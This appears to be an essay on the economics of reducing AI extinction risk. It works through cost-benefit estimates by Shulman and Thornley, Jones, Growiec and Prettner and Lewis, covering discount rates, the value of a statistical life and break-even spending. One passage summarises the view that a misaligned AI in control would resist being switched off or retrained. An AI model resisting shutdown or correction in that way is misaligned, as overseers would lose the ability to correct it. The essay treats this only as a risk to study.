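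Ordinary mortality matters less to someone who cares about their whole family line, or dynasty, because their children can still enjoy whatever they saved. In a dynasty where births exactly replace deaths, ordinary mortality drops out of the calculation and next year's weight is 1 − M. Children are no protection against extinction, because it would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner also work through an evolutionary version, in which what matters is the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only half of them, so having children only partly offsets the risk of death.

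Suppose m is 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years of life, and someone raises their estimate of M from 0.1% a year to 1%. The new figure is close to 10% a decade, about the level of Hubinger's estimate. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 2.6% to 3.5%. The dynasty's rises from 0.1% to 1%, almost the same increase but from a much lower starting point.

This could well discourage people from saving for old age, or from paying for safety research that will take thirty years. Its effect on prevention in general is less clear. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. That exception covers most of the spending anyone would seriously propose, because nobody has a reason to pay for a safety programme they expect to achieve nothing.

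There is still something to the paradox when the danger never goes away. Surviving this year is worth less if extinction is likely next year. Their model makes it possible to calculate how many years people would gain on average if a safety programme permanently halved the yearly risk:

| Yearly extinction risk before halving | Expected years gained by a selfish person | Expected years gained by a dynasty |
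|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |

The higher the risk, the less a dynasty gains from halving it, as the paradox suggests. For a selfish person, raising the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1% makes halving the risk more than six times as valuable. The gain starts to shrink only when the risk passes about 3.5% a year, or 30% a decade. The paradox therefore applies more to people who care about distant descendants than to people who want to protect their own lives.

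It disappears if the danger comes only once, say in the first years of advanced AI, and the world is fairly safe afterwards. Jones treats AI risk this way, as a single event five to twenty years from now. Halving a one-time risk of 10% is worth ten times as much as halving one of 1%, both to selfish people and to dynasties.

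## Does catastrophe prevention pass a government's cost-benefit test?

US rules discount lives at the same rate as money, unlike the British guidance of early 2026. The standard test for a federal spending programme roughly halves the value of a life saved ten years from now. Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing catastrophes still passes this test, even if the government counts only Americans alive today.

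Their package covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The pandemic measures include protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a national system that checks wastewater for new pathogens. For AI, they propose research on making systems do what people intend and on how neural networks work inside, as well as work on rules and institutions.

### The calculation

| Step | Working | Result |
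|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $319.6 billion, rounded up | under $400 billion |
| Cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people | a judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5 billion deaths among 9 billion people, so × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value before discounting | × $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
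| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | × 80% | $517 billion |

The package's expected benefit is about 1.6 times its cost for all Americans and 1.3 times for those alive today. It has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but if it did, it would save more than 180 million Americans.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious numbers. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and they assume the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets the whole benefit on the last. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would shrink them equally, and the ratio would be 3.2 at any discount rate. The 80% is also cautious, because it is a share of life-years. A VSL gives every death the same value, so the share of deaths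 (about 88%) fits better and would raise the last line to $568 billion.

Under their preferred assumptions of a 0.5-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, just over 20 times the cost. Most of the difference comes from the larger cut in risk, which multiplies the result by five. The higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

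### Where the value of a life comes from

European agencies mostly use surveys to estimate what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, while US agencies mainly use wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,420 more a year and kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. Those 10,000 workers receive an extra $14.2 million for one additional expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. Researchers also look at what people spend on smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets.

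The $14.2 million figure is the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, for 2025. It comes from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates online. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) usually does not vary with age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed doubling it for children but dropped that approach in February 2026 (Federal Register 2026). Health economists more often value each year of life, adjusted for the person's health. When Shulman and Thornley check their result this way, at $100,000 a year, the benefit falls to $412 billion. That barely exceeds the $400 billion cost, and the 80% of the benefit that goes to Americans alive today, about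 $330 billion, is less than the cost.

Analysts often use an even lower figure of $50,000 per year of life, which would halve the benefit again. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold dates from the mid-1990s, has never been updated for inflation or higher incomes, and never had much justification. Their reply is fair, since an average American has about 44 years left, so a VSL of $14.2 million implies over $300,000 a year. Still, the cautious version of the calculation passes only if the government values lives as its transport officials do, rather than as many health analysts do.

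### Which discount rate applies?

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates. Its *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) uses 7% a year after inflation as the base case for spending programmes. That was roughly what an average private investment earned before tax, so the rate is based on what the money could have earned elsewhere rather than on the Ramsey rule.

In 2023, the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulations, and lowered the central discount rate to 2%, as the journal article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains. Under the Trump administration, OMB withdrew the revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and returned to the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. Two months later, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 rules for spending.

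Shulman and Thornley describe 7% as the highest discount rate that regulators use. It is now the standard rate for a spending package like theirs. OMB (2026) also publishes much lower rates based on government borrowing costs, such as 1.6% over ten years, but says they do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

Over ten years, the choice of rate matters less than the argument over it might suggest. With the current VSL and a 0.1-point cut in risk, the package passes at all the main rates:

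| Discount rate | Value kept after ten years | Benefit to all Americans | Benefit to Americans alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 51% | $1.31 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 3% | 74% | $1.92 trillion | $1.53 trillion |
| 2% | 82% | $2.11 trillion | $1.69 trillion |

The costs need updating too. If they have risen by 20% since 2021, as the VSL has, the package now costs about $480 billion. OMB also asks analysts to repeat the calculation with public spending increased by a quarter, because taxes discourage work and investment. That brings the cost to about $600 billion, still well below the $1.05 trillion benefit to Americans alive today. With the original $7 million VSL and 2021 costs, the same increase brings the cost to $500 billion, only slightly below the $517 billion benefit.

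These figures assume an ordinary economy. In an AI boom, private investments would probably earn far more than 7%, and OMB says it will update the discount rate if returns change significantly. With 30% growth and η = 2, an analyst who raised the rate to match those returns but forgot that the VSL would rise too would shrink the $1.27 trillion to less than $7 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

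### Where does the 0.1 points come from?

Nobody has measured how much the package would reduce the risk. To argue that a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in what we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call this "a low bar".

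The thought experiment clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it. It gives someone who thinks the right number is one world in 5,000 no reason to change their mind. At one in 5,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit is only $129 billion, and the package needs about one in 1,600 to break even.

Using Ord's estimates for the three dangers, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the ten-year risk, which seems reasonable for $400 billion. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from one government in ten years.

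Under government rules, OMB accepts this sort of guess as a single best estimate if it is unbiased, but wants analysts to explain where their probabilities come from and to show how the result changes with the main assumptions. Shulman and Thornley are much better at showing how their result changes than at explaining where their probability comes from. They say that a full defence of the number would take more space than they have.

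Ordinary pandemics alone may be enough to justify the package's pandemic measures, which make up about 94% of its cost, or around $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year.

There has never been an AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19, so the case for spending on AI safety depends entirely on forecasts and judgement.

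### AI on its own

Shulman and Thornley's package allows "up to $10 billion" over the decade for AI safety and governance, only about 3% of the total, and they do not say how they would divide it. They argue that AI work passes a cost-benefit test, but they don't run the test for AI separately.

It is easy to do so without guessing how well the money would work, by asking how much it would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. US agencies have used this kind of break-even analysis before, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) describes. For $10 billion, the answers are:

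| Assumptions | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| VSL $7 million, 7%, all Americans | 0.0015 | 1 in 65,000 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | 0.0019 | 1 in 52,000 |
| The same, with costs raised by a quarter for taxes | 0.0024 | 1 in 41,000 |
| VSL $14.2 million, otherwise as in the row above | 0.0012 | 1 in 84,000 |
| VSL $11.8 million, 3%, all Americans, no tax adjustment | 0.0006 | 1 in 161,000 |

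The strictest of these is 1 in 41,000. If the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade is about 1%, as Ord's estimate implies, the $10 billion would have to remove about one part in 430 of that risk. The median superforecaster is more sceptical and gives a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. The money would then have to remove nearly 3% of the risk, after allowing for the fact that extinction would kill every American rather than five in nine. That would be harder, but it is not an absurd expectation for a programme of this size.

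Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote. Another $1 billion a year would have increased that more than tenfold, and they expected the first money spent to do the most good. They also note that safety measures can overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first one adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. The value of public spending therefore depends on how much safety work AI companies would do without it.

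A more serious worry is that safety work could backfire. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Suppose a programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing one. On balance it reduces the risk by only 1 in 110,000, so it fails the cost-benefit test in every row of the table except the last. When the break-even point is this low, even small harmful effects can determine whether a programme passes.

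A low break-even point doesn't help a government choose between projects either. Dozens of AI safety proposals could plausibly beat 1 in 41,000, even though some are much worse than others. The test gives good reason to spend $10 billion on AI safety, but officials would still need evidence about which work reduces risk most.

### Do job risks tell us how to value a catastrophe?

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from the choices of workers who accept a small extra risk of death for higher pay. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, and nobody would have agreed to the risk.

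The cautious calculation assumes a cut in risk of 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about half of 1 in 10,000 a year. A VSL can be applied to a change that small, which is well within the range that researchers study in workplaces. The method doesn't work for large risks. If the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe were 10%, a VSL of $14.2 million would imply that the average American would pay $1.42 million to remove it, which most could not afford. A VSL can therefore show that some spending is worthwhile, but not how much people would pay to remove the whole danger.

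Wages may understate how much most people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Workers who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than others do, and they can leave their extra pay to their families, who might die with them in a catastrophe. The 330 million Americans in the calculation already include children, so adding what parents would pay to protect them would count the same benefit twice. Shulman and Thornley accept a general form of this point, that people who care about the benefits to others usually also care about what others have to pay, and the two cancel out.

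Shulman and Thornley do argue for a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) on different grounds. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended valuing deaths from cancer more highly than deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. Whether it applies to AI is less clear, since nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would kill people. Deaths from an engineered disease might justify the higher figure, but very quick deaths might not.

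A worker who demands higher pay for a dangerous job believes the job is dangerous. Many voters, however, may not believe that AI could kill them, and would pay little to prevent it if asked today. Shulman and Thornley multiply the VSL by a forecaster's estimate of the risk to find what people would pay if they accepted that estimate. Governments routinely do the same for pollution, where few citizens know their own risk, but those risk estimates are supported by death statistics.

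### Who else should pay?

OMB tells analysts to focus on benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. This leaves out most of the people the package would protect. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives in expectation, and fewer than 4% of them are American.

It also means the argument is much stronger in the United States than in smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. If Britain paid for the whole $400 billion package, its own people would get only about 13 cents in benefits for each dollar spent, on the cautious assumptions. The $10 billion for AI would still pass the test if it cut the risk by about 1 in 5,000.

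Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. For example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries. Each country would still be tempted to let the others pay. This may not be a serious obstacle for AI safety, because the United States could pay the full $10 billion itself and still come out ahead if the work cut the risk by as little as 0.0025 percentage points (1 in 40,000).

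## What share of national income would selfish citizens spend on AI safety?

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The US economy lost nearly 4% of its output as people responded to that risk by cutting back on work, travel and shopping. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a risk of death over the next decade, so spending a similar share of income on AI safety might be worthwhile.

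The parallel is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also the death rate with precautions in place, so it doesn't show how many deaths the precautions prevented. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed home mainly protected themselves. Someone who pays for AI safety, by contrast, is no safer than a neighbour who pays nothing.

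In Jones's model, under baseline assumptions, people who care only about themselves would spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. But the calculation leaves out most of the cost. If all ten years of spending are counted, the same assumptions justify spending nothing when the risk is 1%, and spending reaches 15.8% only when the risk is about 10%. Jones's more modest suggestion of about $100 billion a year is much easier to defend.

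### Choosing between consumption and safety

The model is a country of identical people who care only about their own lives. Each has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a set period, ten years in the baseline, AI either kills everyone or poses no further danger.

The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as people spend more. (This δ has nothing to do with pure time preference.) The rest of a survivor's life is worth V, and β discounts it because it comes later. People choose x to make this as large as possible:

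**u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV**

Suppose everyone spends one more dollar on safety. They lose the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought, u′(c). In return the risk of extinction falls by −δ′(x), with a minus sign because the slope of δ is negative, and that is worth −δ′(x)βV. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing as it brings:

**u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV**

Economists call this the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns it into a statement about shares of income:

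**x/c = [−xδ′(x)/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)]**

The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, the first bracket is effectiveness, the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. The second term is the risk, and the third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones tries some deliberately low numbers. If 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, selfish citizens would spend 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, of national income. Because the three factors multiply, a high risk isn't enough to justify spending. If money can't reduce the risk, selfish people should spend it on their own consumption instead.

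### How Jones reaches 15.8%

In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody does anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If x is the share of GDP that people spend each year for ten years, the risk is

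**δ(x) = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93x)**

An average American with 40 years left to live values their life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Only 30 of those years remain when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the figure to 135 years. Discounting by 1% a year lowers it to about 122. Eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed is therefore worth 0.5% × 122, or about 0.6 of a year's income per person.

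With η = 2 and income set to 1, the first-order condition becomes

**e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)²**

where 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122. Both sides come to about 3 when x is 0.158, which gives the answer of 15.8% of GDP. The spending would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
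|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
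| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Selfish citizens would spend only slightly more per year on AI safety if the danger were closer. They would have more of their lives left to protect, but their spending would have less time to reduce the risk. If the danger were 20 years away, they would spend less each year but more in total.

The last row adds what Jones calls modest altruism, the assumption that people also care about a future population the size of today's. They value each of those lives at twice that of an average living American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. This nearly doubles the share of income they would spend, even though it counts only a tiny part of the future longtermists care about.

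Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the main assumptions at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of that share. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the danger came in 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

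That leaves about 2% of runs in which the best level of spending is above zero but below 1% of GDP. Real spending on AI safety is in that range, so nearly every run implies that it is far too low or should be zero. Jones picked the ranges to cover a broad set of views and made every value within them equally likely, so the percentages do not measure how likely each answer is to be right.

### When is it best to spend nothing?

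People should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs them more than it brings, which happens when u′(y) > −δ′(0)βV. With Jones's formula for the risk, this is roughly

**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

Here ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP (willingness to pay) is the maximum people would give up to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

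According to Jones, the product would fall below 1 for someone who believed that money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, that a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part, or that the risk was 0.1% instead of 1%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at roughly 0.05% a decade and would therefore spend nothing.

But T should not be in this condition. Spending 1% of income for ten years does about ten times as much good as spending it for one year, and it also costs ten times as much. Jones's equation includes the extra good but only one year of the cost. The mistake comes from mixing units, because the equation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income.

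We can check this using only Jones's own figures. In slides presented in August 2025, Jones repeats that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, people would be giving up a year's income for a reduction worth about 0.3 years' income to them. The full baseline programme would also cost more than it is worth. It takes 15.8% of income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income, while removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 1.2 years' income.

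Without the T, people should spend nothing if ξ × WTP is below 1. It is about 0.3 in the baseline. (The exact formula gives 0.42, meaning that the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety.) Solving the corrected equation for different levels of risk, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, gives these results:

| Risk of extinction without safety spending | Jones's equation | With all ten years of cost counted |
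|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.4%. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would spend at least 15.8% of GDP. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of about 1% a decade would spend nothing. At Ord's estimate, only the altruistic variation in Jones's table still justifies any spending, and the share falls from 29.5% to about 4.9%.

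The simulation results change just as much. With the cost counted in full, optimal spending would be zero in more than four in five runs. Jones also ran a version in which the risk could be as high as 10%, where optimal spending averaged 20.7% of GDP. With the correction, some spending would still be optimal in about half of those runs.

Jones's simplest argument does not have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is between 5% and 6% of income a year. But this figure assumes the spending would remove the whole risk for certain, which no available option does.

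### What would the money have to achieve?

The shape of Jones's curve matters as much as its baseline numbers. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the five-hundredth. In most fields people do the best and cheapest projects first, so a small programme can be worth its cost even if spending a whole year's GDP would be wasteful.

A better question is therefore how much risk a given programme would have to remove. For 340 million Americans, using Jones's discounted value of a life, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $23 trillion. The break-even points follow:

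| Yearly spending, kept up for ten years | Total cost | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.04 | 4% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion | 0.13 | 13% |
| $4.9 trillion (15.8% of GDP) | $49 trillion | 2.1 | more than all of it |

Jones ends the August slides by calling it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. That would be a good investment if it removed more than about 1/23 of a 1% risk. This target is plausible, but on Jones's own curve the spending would achieve only about a quarter of the reduction needed. To defend the $100 billion, you have to think the curve understates how much the first trillion dollars would reduce the risk.

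Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending would reduce risk. Their cautious assumption was that $400 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same money would cut the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley were considering pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Still, neither figure comes from data, and although both were meant to be reasonable, they differ by more than a factor of twenty.

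### What does safety money buy?

Chevalier finds Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute, but compares AI with asteroids, a danger that engineers understand much better. The United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, which showed that the method works. Chevalier guesses that the whole effort has permanently halved the risk from large asteroids, and that it cut the chance of the US population being wiped out over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points.

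Even at a generous total cost of $3 billion, each life saved in expectation cost about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Chevalier infers from this that Americans spend much less on preventing extinction than the standard value of a life implies, even though 60% of adults in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. The inference works only if more money would have kept reducing the risk at the same rate. If the money already spent achieved most of the possible reduction, the low cost per life just means that the spending was good value.

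AI safety has had no such demonstration. Researchers can measure whether a model misbehaves less often in tests, but they have no accepted way to estimate how much that lowers the chance of extinction. Chevalier describes the technology for reducing AI risk as less effective and less well defined than asteroid deflection. Jones's slides end with the open question "What are some effective mitigation strategies?"

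Spending on AI safety might achieve little. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that an AI system with the wrong goals would not let people switch it off or retrain it once it was in control, so the methods for giving it the right goals have to work the first time. They add that if such systems are only a few years away, researchers have very little time, and extra funding can't give them more. The industry's main plan, as they describe it, is to have each generation of AI help supervise and train the next, and some researchers doubt that current methods can work at all.

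Jones suggests ways to spend the money besides research grants, including slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones mentions a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. The tax would presumably also slow development a little.

Measures like these are hard to fit into the model, which treats AI progress as given and safety as something people buy separately. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. Much of what people would give up would then be benefits of AI that arrive late or not at all, and a safety budget doesn't include that loss.

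Other countries' reactions also affect how much the money achieves, especially if it pays for restrictions on American AI. Chevalier warns that poorer countries, which have more to gain from rapid growth, might respond by taking more risks, which would undo some of the benefit. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which may believe that slowing down would only let a less careful rival get ahead.

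### How much do people spend now?

Charitable funders gave about $0.55 billion for AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of grant-makers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to increase its giving from $400 million to $1 billion, more than half of the 2026 total. Another $350 million should come through Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

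These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and the digest doesn't cover governments or what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A New York Times column, reprinted by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, reports an earlier estimate that global spending was a little over $100 million in 2024. That estimate used a different set of grant records, so comparing it with these totals overstates how fast spending has grown.

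Even so, $1.8 billion is less than 0.01% of US GDP. It would have to rise 55-fold to reach Jones's $100 billion and more than 170-fold to reach 1% of GDP. In the discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP.

Even a small reduction in risk would justify spending at the present level. Ten years at $1.8 billion a year would cost $18 billion, and Americans alone should be willing to pay that to remove a little less than a thousandth of a 1% risk. The first extra dollars are probably less valuable than they were when Shulman and Thornley proposed spending up to $10 billion over a decade, because private donors now expect to give more per year than that programme would have.

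The field would probably also struggle to use $310 billion a year at short notice. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. If ten times as many work on it now, $310 billion would come to about $78 million each. Much of the budget would have to go to computing power, new institutions or compensation for slower development. A steady rise over several years would probably achieve more per dollar than a sudden jump, but if timelines are short, there may not be enough time for one.

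### A planner who values the long future

Growiec and Prettner replace the selfish citizen with a planner who adds up humanity's wellbeing over all future years, discounted at a constant rate. They ask what share of consumption this planner would give up every year, forever, to make AI safe. They assume this payment guarantees safety, so their estimate doesn't depend on how effective safety spending is and can't be compared directly with Jones's 15.8%.

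With η = 1 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would pay more the faster AI made the economy grow:

| Yearly growth with AI | Share of consumption given up to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction | Share given up to avoid a 1% chance at once and a further 1% chance 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 15% |
| 10% | 76% | 17% |
| 20% | 82% | 21% |
| 30% | 87% | 25% |
| 40% | 91% | 29% |

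Growth raises the benefit of AI safety because it makes the future that extinction would destroy more valuable. When η = 1, giving up a fixed share of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount however rich people are, so growth doesn't make paying for safety more painful. The sacrifice is also less severe than it sounds, because people who gave up 87% of their consumption would start at about an eighth of today's level but return to today's level after about seven years of 30% growth.

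Some of these results depend on an odd choice of scale. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the least a person can survive on, and they assign no value to a year lived at that minimum. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. On this scale, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption when η = 1, more than twice the 4.5 that Jones's figures imply.

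With η = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the same scale makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, and the value of a statistical life would be hundreds of millions of dollars. They find that this planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction, and would build AI capable of taking over only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%, even if the AI would bring 30% growth.

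Resetting the scale so that a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption raises that limit from 0.28% to about 20%, but has much less effect on what the planner would pay for safety. To remove a 10% risk at 30% growth, the planner would still give up about 77% of consumption with η = 1, and 88% with η = 1.5. At 5% growth and η = 1, the new scale lowers the share from 71% to 46%. The change therefore undermines the paper's argument for refusing almost any risk, but not its argument for paying a lot for safety.

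Growiec and Prettner's planner differs most from Jones's citizens when the danger is far away. At 30% growth, η = 1 and a 3% discount rate, nearly half of the wellbeing the planner wants to protect lies more than 40 years ahead. If extinction were certain to come 100 years after an AI takeover, the planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to prevent it. People who cared only about their own lives would pay almost nothing, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

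## Is AI safety a good buy for one person acting alone?

A donor who wants to help others can reasonably give to AI safety even if only people alive today count. But AI safety beats the best health charities only if the danger is large, near and fairly cheap to reduce. A donation isn't worth it for someone who only wants to protect themselves, because their own share of the benefit is tiny. They still have good reason to support a tax that makes everyone pay.

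### What does it cost to save a year of life?

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough first estimate of the value of preventing extinction, counting only the benefits to people alive today. The estimate covers extinction from any cause, not only AI.

Lewis starts with 7.6 billion people who have an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so they would lose an average of 32.5 years each if everyone died tomorrow. Lewis then assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a century, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of each year's risk. That last assumption is taken from a paper on biological threats.

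| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years lost if everyone died now | 7.6 billion × 32.5 | 247 billion |
| Risk of extinction in one year | 1% ÷ 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cut in that risk for $1 billion | a hundredth of it | 1 in 1 million |
| Life-years saved on average | 247 billion ÷ 1 million | 247,000 |
| Cost per life-year | $1 billion ÷ 247,000 | about $4,000 |

Lewis's published estimate is higher, at $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers for the uncertain inputs. With those ranges, the project saves about 330,000 life-years on average, or one for every $3,000. The $9,200 appears to be the average cost per life-year across all the simulated cases, and the cases where the money does very little raise that average.

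Averaging the possible costs per life-year overstates what a donor pays for each life-year saved. Suppose a $9,000 gift is equally likely to save one life-year or nine. The cost per life-year is either $9,000 or $1,000, which averages $5,000. But the gift saves five life-years on average, so a donor who makes many such gifts pays about $1,800 per life-year.

Subtracting the average age from life expectancy also overstates the cost, because people who have already reached 38 will on average live past 70.5. Using the world's age structure instead gives about 44 remaining years per person, which lowers the cost from $3,000 to about $2,200.

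Lewis rounds the answer to $10,000 and concludes that preventing extinction is a good buy compared with extra health care in rich countries, but not compared with the best global health charities. Shulman and Thornley note that Britain's health service has a guideline of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life, which confirms the first comparison.

The second comparison also holds on Lewis's assumptions. According to *Our Top Charities* (updated September 2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, grants for malaria nets save a life for about $5,500 on average. Malaria mostly kills small children, so if each child who is saved lives another 60 years, nets cost about $90 per life-year. Nets are then over 20 times as cost-effective as Lewis's project, even if the project costs $2,200 per life-year.

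### Why did a later estimate favour AI safety?

By contrast, a rough estimate from 2022 put the cost of saving a life at $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through global health programmes such as bed nets. It was posted on a forum for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good.

The AI figure assumes that $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in all, would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk. That is a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million lives on average if 8 billion people are at risk. Lewis's central values give about $132,000 per life, roughly 350 times as much. Two assumptions account for nearly all of the gap:

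| Input | Lewis | 2022 forum estimate | Effect on cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the century | 1%, all causes | 10%, AI only | ÷ 10 |
| Cost of removing a hundredth of it | $100 billion | $3 billion | ÷ 33 |
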